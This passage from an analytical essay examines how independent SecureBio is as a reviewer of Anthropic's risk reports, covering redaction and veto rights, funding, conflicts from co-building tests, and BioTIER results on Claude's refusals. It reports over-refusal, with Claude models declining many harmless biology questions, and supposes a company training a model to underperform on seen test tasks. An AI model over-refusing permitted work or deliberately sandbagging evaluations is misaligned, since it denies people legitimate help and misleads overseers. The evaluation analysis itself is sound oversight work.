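Anthropic's August report contained an omission of this kind that readers of the public version could not have spotted. Anthropic wrote there that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

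The public sentence wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about that guess. A reader would have concluded that the speed-up was well below two. The missing sentence seems unlikely to have helped a competitor build a better model. The public learned of the difference because METR had read both versions and could write about it.

The same thing could easily happen in a chapter on weapons. Anthropic might write publicly that a model does not replace a world-leading specialist, and privately that it plausibly does in some fields. SecureBio would see both statements if it had the unredacted text, but would need permission to tell anyone about the second. Anthropic gave METR that permission for automated research, which is a good sign. It would be better if SecureBio's contract gave it the right to point out any place where the private text is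 more worrying than the public one.

Evaluators can warn readers only about omissions they know of, so no statement about redactions would have revealed the classifier gap that Constantin described.

#### A review that never appears

A veto is the hardest omission to notice because there is no published text in which to mark it. SecureBio has an advantage because Anthropic has announced the current review, so people would start asking why if nothing came out by the summer of 2027. But they could not tell whether the review had been vetoed or was only delayed, and Anthropic has not given a deadline.

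SecureBio could ask for a right to disclose a veto, similar to METR's right to disclose redactions. It could then state in one sentence that it had finished its review and Anthropic had refused to let it publish. This would reveal no secrets or hazardous information. Anthropic could still keep the review private, but doing so would raise suspicion. If Anthropic never expects to use its veto, it should find this right easy to grant.

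### SecureBio's rule on redaction

SecureBio has published its own rules for assessing models, which build on a standard that it helped develop as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Under these rules, an AI company may not redact SecureBio's results to hide a model's performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio shows companies its reports in advance so that they can identify confidential business information for redaction. It also withholds information hazards and protected intellectual property. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

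The pilot's terms only partly fit these rules. A right to redact would fit if Anthropic could remove only hazards and business secrets, but 春夏冬 does not give the limits of that right. A veto conflicts with the rules' purpose because it lets a company block the whole review, including unfavourable findings that the rules forbid it to redact. Anthropic did not veto the pilot, but it is unclear whether it redacted anything.

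SecureBio may not have broken its own rules by accepting these terms. It wrote the rules for "every model assessment", and they mostly concern tests: which version of a model SecureBio used, which tools the model had, and how SecureBio keeps its questions secret. The pilot was an external review, so the rules, read literally, don't apply to it. SecureBio also mentions in the rules its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that METR evaluated before its release in June, so it may have agreed to the pilot's terms before it wrote the current version of the rules.

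There is also a practical reason to treat the two kinds of work differently. When SecureBio tests a model, it produces the results itself and they contain few of the company's secrets, whereas nearly all the evidence for a risk report review comes from the company. Anthropic therefore has a stronger case for withholding material from a review than from test scores. If SecureBio applied its rules unchanged, it would either promise more openness than it could deliver or have to refuse a lot of useful work.

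But this argument covers only the evidence. SecureBio's judgement of that evidence is its own work in both cases, and should be protected for the same reason. Readers of a risk report want to know whether independent specialists found the report's argument convincing, and they can't know that if the company can remove a negative judgement. The sensible rule for external reviews would let Anthropic withhold its own material in agreed categories, while SecureBio kept control of its ratings, its disagreements and its statement about what was missing. This would be a small extension of SecureBio's current practice, since it already insists on controlling the analysis and write-up of its public reports on models.

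SecureBio may have had little choice about accepting Anthropic's veto over publication in the pilot. A small nonprofit that demands full publication rights for a first review may not get to do the review, and a review with a veto is better than none. This excuse is weaker now that Anthropic has agreed to let evaluators at levels 2 and 3 publish without its approval. Publication rights also don't have to depend on access. Anthropic could drop the veto and still give SecureBio only the same documents as before, with no desk, laptop or internal tools.

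## How independent SecureBio is of Anthropic

In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that owned shares would lose money by publishing bad news. One that relied on the company's fees might worry about losing them, and one that relied on the company's cooperation might be unable to work if the company withdrew it.

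SecureBio seems to meet the first condition. It is a nonprofit, and neither organisation has disclosed anything to suggest that SecureBio owns part of Anthropic. The other two conditions are matters of degree, because almost every organisation that tests advanced AI models gets something from the companies that make them, such as fees or early access. In practice, SecureBio's independence depends on how much it would lose if Anthropic stopped working with it.

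### SecureBio's own rules

Anthropic's definition doesn't mention control over methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for advanced AI developers, lists "methodological independence" among the things outside assessments can add. An evaluator that took no money from Anthropic could still have little independence if Anthropic chose its questions.

SecureBio's rules cover methods as well as money. SecureBio published them around the start of July 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things*. They build on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, under which evaluators seek enough access to do the job, minimise conflicts of interest, make their own analytic decisions, describe their methods and results openly, and protect sensitive information.

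SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money from other companies. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding, along with any other potential conflict of interest. These rules formally cover only model assessments, but they show what SecureBio thinks independence requires.

| SecureBio's rule | Its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
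|---|---|
| Funding never depends on the results | The funding terms are unclear |
| Public reports disclose any funding | The review of the August chapters hasn't appeared yet |
| No AI developer controls its work | Anthropic could veto the pilot, and can probably veto the current review |
| SecureBio decides its methods | It asked more than 70 questions in the pilot, but relied mostly on evidence from Anthropic |
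| SecureBio controls the analysis and writing | Anthropic had a right to redact the pilot, with undisclosed limits |

It is unclear whether Anthropic pays for the current review. 春夏冬 describes the pilot's terms in some detail but doesn't mention a fee. If SecureBio treats the review like a model assessment, it will disclose the answer when it publishes.

A fee that only covered costs would be a fairly small problem. Companies pay their own auditors, and SecureBio's rule against contingent funding would stop Anthropic from paying more for a favourable review. But the rule doesn't cover repeat business, so a company that dislikes a review can pay the full fee and hire someone else next time.

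Anthropic has said it will consider a wider engagement with SecureBio after the current review. SecureBio has a lot to gain from that work, which gives it a reason to be agreeable even if nobody at Anthropic hints that the work depends on it. Anthropic could remove much of the pressure by committing to the next engagement before it sees the review. It could also leave the decision to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already has the power to approve reviewers.

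### Where SecureBio's money comes from

SecureBio's AI team has several sources of income. Mueller and Donoughe mention a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum. The team also licenses its tests to several frontier labs and has done evaluation projects with such labs, including measuring how well human experts do on a test. It also receives government money through the US and European contracts.

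This variety of funding is reassuring, because the Coefficient Giving grant and the government contracts would presumably continue if Anthropic ended its relationship with SecureBio. The Forum's grants are less independent than they look, since Anthropic is one of its founding members, but Anthropic would have more trouble cutting off a grant from a shared body than a fee it pays directly.

Licensing deserves more attention than any fee for a single review because it can bring in money every year. Mueller and Donoughe call it "a more durable model", but they don't name the labs that buy licences or give any amounts. SecureBio could settle most of the doubt by publishing the share of its AI team's income that comes from Anthropic, since readers would reasonably be much more concerned by 40% than by 2%.

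SecureBio can't review confidential chapters unless Anthropic provides them, so it can't avoid all operational dependence on Anthropic. METR has the same problem. A literal reading of Anthropic's definition would therefore disqualify everyone who reviews the company's private documents. A more sensible test is whether the evaluator could keep operating without Anthropic, and SecureBio probably could.

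### The tests SecureBio helped to build

SecureBio also has a largely non-financial conflict of interest, because it helped create some of the evidence Anthropic uses. According to hugobowne's page *SecureBio*, the organisation co-developed several automated tests Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview.

One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can work out what has gone wrong with a complicated laboratory procedure, often from both text and images. Many questions require tacit knowledge that people pick up at the bench rather than from papers. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, so a model can outscore them while getting most of the questions wrong.

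The long-form virology tasks, which SecureBio developed with the consulting firms Deloitte and Signature Science, test planning. The model designs a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from beginning to end, so one bad decision can make it fail even if it has all the relevant facts. A third test measures whether a model could get around the checks that gene synthesis companies run on their orders.

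#### The objection to reviewing one's own tests

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, has criticised how "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". SecureBio is in a milder version of this position, because it helped write the tests Anthropic used and now judges Anthropic's interpretation of the results.

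If one of the long-form tasks is badly designed, even a very capable model could fail it for an irrelevant reason, and Anthropic could then cite the failure as evidence that the model is not very dangerous. The task's designers are poorly placed to notice the flaw, because they have already decided that the task makes sense. They would also have a reason to play it down, since SecureBio earns money from its tests.

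This conflict of interest makes SecureBio's judgement less reliable, but the bias wouldn't always favour Anthropic. SecureBio benefits when people take its tests seriously, and Claude has scored comfortably above experts on its virology test. If SecureBio gave that result too much weight, it would overestimate the danger.

The usual reply, which has some merit, is that few other organisations know enough to do the review. A reviewer needs to understand virology, AI testing and how people might misuse both, and someone with that background has quite likely already helped to build a test. Anthropic could find a reviewer with no connection to any of the tests, but that reviewer might know much less.

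SecureBio also keeps some test tasks entirely private. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its other private tests, and it reports only summary scores so that companies can't work on particular tasks. The entirely private tasks are a good defence against cheating. If a company trained a model to do badly on the tasks it had seen, to make the model look safe, the model would probably do much better on the tasks the company hadn't seen.

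But if a test is badly chosen, keeping its tasks private doesn't make it a better measure of whether a group could make a weapon. Private tasks also help only if someone runs the test, and there is no sign that SecureBio ran any tests for the pilot.

SecureBio could reduce the problem by identifying which tests in the August chapters it helped to make and asking an outside virologist to review those passages. It could also grade Anthropic's chapters against the rules proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), so that readers could see whether it had been easier on its own tests than on others. The rules cover how AI companies should report chemical and biological tests, including what each test measures, how the company ran it and how the results affected its decisions. Two of the paper's co-authors work at SecureBio and two at METR.

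The conflict could get worse if Anthropic follows otherwise good advice. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which criticised Anthropic's assessment of the model, recommends working with third parties both to develop new tests for novel weapons and to conduct independent risk assessments. But an organisation that helps develop the tests becomes a less independent choice for the assessments. Because so few specialists are available, Anthropic should probably decide early which of them it wants as test builders and which as reviewers.

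#### Help with safeguards

Anthropic's argument in the August report relies more on safeguards and experts' impressions than on test scores. SecureBio's tests may therefore be less of a problem for its independence than any help it has given with safeguards.

Mueller and Donoughe write that SecureBio has given labs datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which informed the design of several frontier models. The labs use such lists to filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from. SecureBio has also contributed to work on preventing biological jailbreaks. Mueller and Donoughe don't name the labs, so Anthropic may or may not be among them.

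If it is, SecureBio could be reviewing safeguards that it helped to design. Accountants treat this as a serious conflict, so an auditor generally can't prepare a company's accounts and then certify them. But filtering training data is different from running blocking classifiers, so SecureBio might have helped with the filtering and still judge the classifiers fairly. Its promise to disclose potential conflicts would also cover this one, if SecureBio applied that promise to external reviews.

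### SecureBio's work outside Anthropic's control

SecureBio also tests Claude models in public, where Anthropic has no veto. Its main tool for this is BioTIER, a benchmark that measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote 542 prompts for it and sorted them into three tiers (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026).

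| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research with both legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless questions, some of them close to dangerous topics | Everyone |

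The first two tiers produce the BioTIER-refuse score, the percentage of prompts that a model refuses for an ordinary user. The third tier produces the BioTIER-permit score, the percentage that it answers. The two scores are useful only together, because a model that refused every question would get 100% on BioTIER-refuse and zero on BioTIER-permit.

#### What BioTIER found about Claude

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers, giving each model every prompt ten times. Claude models were the best at refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts it should have refused, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. But Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest BioTIER-permit score, at 76.3%. Most models scored above 98%.

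SecureBio published two other results that are less flattering to Anthropic. One is that Anthropic's protections vary a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only 41.1% of the prompts. Marshall and colleagues explain that Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. This is reasonable, since weaker models help an attacker less. But the misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos, so a reviewer should ask how well Anthropic protects its less capable models.

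SecureBio also found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one particular topic. The same topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts answered by the four Claude models with the highest refusal scores. SecureBio withheld the topic's name for safety but publicly disclosed the weakness and its size.

These findings are some of the best evidence of SecureBio's independence, because it published them in July, the same month as its pilot review. If SecureBio had been afraid of upsetting Anthropic, it could have reported only that Claude came first.

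#### The change in November

Since October, SecureBio has been running BioTIER regularly to see how safeguards change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the BioTIER-permit score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, a gain of about 28 of the 144 harmless questions. The model's BioTIER-refuse score stayed near 99%.

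SecureBio attributes the rise to a change in the safeguards around the model, which were blocking fewer questions before the model could respond. On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for its 5.2 models that it had continued to reduce false positives in its safety classifiers, which fits SecureBio's result.

This looks like an improvement, because biologists got more answers while people asking dangerous questions directly got almost nothing extra. Anthropic still had plenty of room to improve, since Opus 5.5 refused more than four in ten of the harmless questions.

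The results are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards resist determined attackers. BioTIER puts each question in a single message, with no follow-ups or attempts to find a jailbreak. It also counts an answer that contains the substance of what was requested, without checking whether the answer is correct or useful in practice. Anthropic could make its classifiers easier to trick without changing either score much.

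#### What outside tests add to a review of documents

A review of the August report covers only Anthropic's position on 15 July, but SecureBio can use BioTIER to see what the public models did last week. If Anthropic accidentally switched off the blocking classifiers on its public service, the BioTIER-refuse score would probably fall at the next run, and SecureBio could report the drop without asking anyone's permission.

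But SecureBio can run BioTIER only on public models, so it wouldn't have caught the eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms. It also can't use BioTIER to test Anthropic's internal Model 2 or to check how the company vets the users it exempts from the classifiers.

The two kinds of work would be more useful together. If Anthropic wrote that a classifier blocks nearly all dangerous questions, SecureBio could compare that with its own BioTIER results and ask Anthropic about any difference. It is unclear whether SecureBio is doing this in the current review, but SecureBio wouldn't need new access to do it.

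#### Work for OpenAI and governments

SecureBio also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. It published its own report on GPT-5.5, separately from OpenAI's. When results are safe to disclose, it publishes a report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

SecureBio's work for OpenAI and other clients makes it less dependent on Anthropic. It also discourages a lenient review, because those clients would have less reason to want SecureBio's approval if it were found to have gone easy on Anthropic. Working for a rival could also bias SecureBio against Anthropic, but nothing suggests that it has treated Anthropic unfairly.

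The European contract is probably a better safeguard. The client, the European Commission's AI Office, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic's, so it has good reason to want an evaluator that finds problems. SecureBio says it will supply the office with existing tests over three years, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and develop new ones where there are gaps. It will also compare AI models with human experts and build the systems for running the tests.

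### Who should pay for outside evaluation

SecureBio's ties to Anthropic look small compared with Accenture's. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

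Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are probably a small part of its income, so it may not be seriously dependent on Anthropic financially. But Accenture has built a lot of its own work around an Anthropic product, which would be hard to reconcile with a definition of independence that excludes operational dependence.

Anthropic thinks payment should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund, and says it is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. According to 春夏冬, it is also discussing an arrangement with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation.

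METR can probably afford this, since it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. A smaller nonprofit would find it harder, and 春夏冬 doesn't say whether SecureBio is part of these discussions. It is also a little odd for charitable donors to pay for checks on a company that could easily afford them, although donor funding does leave the reviewer more independent than company funding would.

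In any case, donors can't support a whole industry of evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together to start it.

A common fund would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator by withdrawing funding. But if the companies' forum also chose the evaluators, it might favour those that no member found troublesome. SecureBio's grants from the Forum already raise this problem on a small scale.

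Who chooses the evaluator may matter more than who pays. In the United States, the main federal supervisor of national banks gets most of its money from fees on those banks, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an examiner's findings. Governments could similarly charge AI developers and have a public body choose the evaluators. A public body can be slow or come under political pressure, but Anthropic would no longer select the organisations that evaluate it.

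Anthropic aims to have its proposal on government support ready by 15 December 2026. Governments would need much longer to act on it, so SecureBio will almost certainly finish its current review without government funding.
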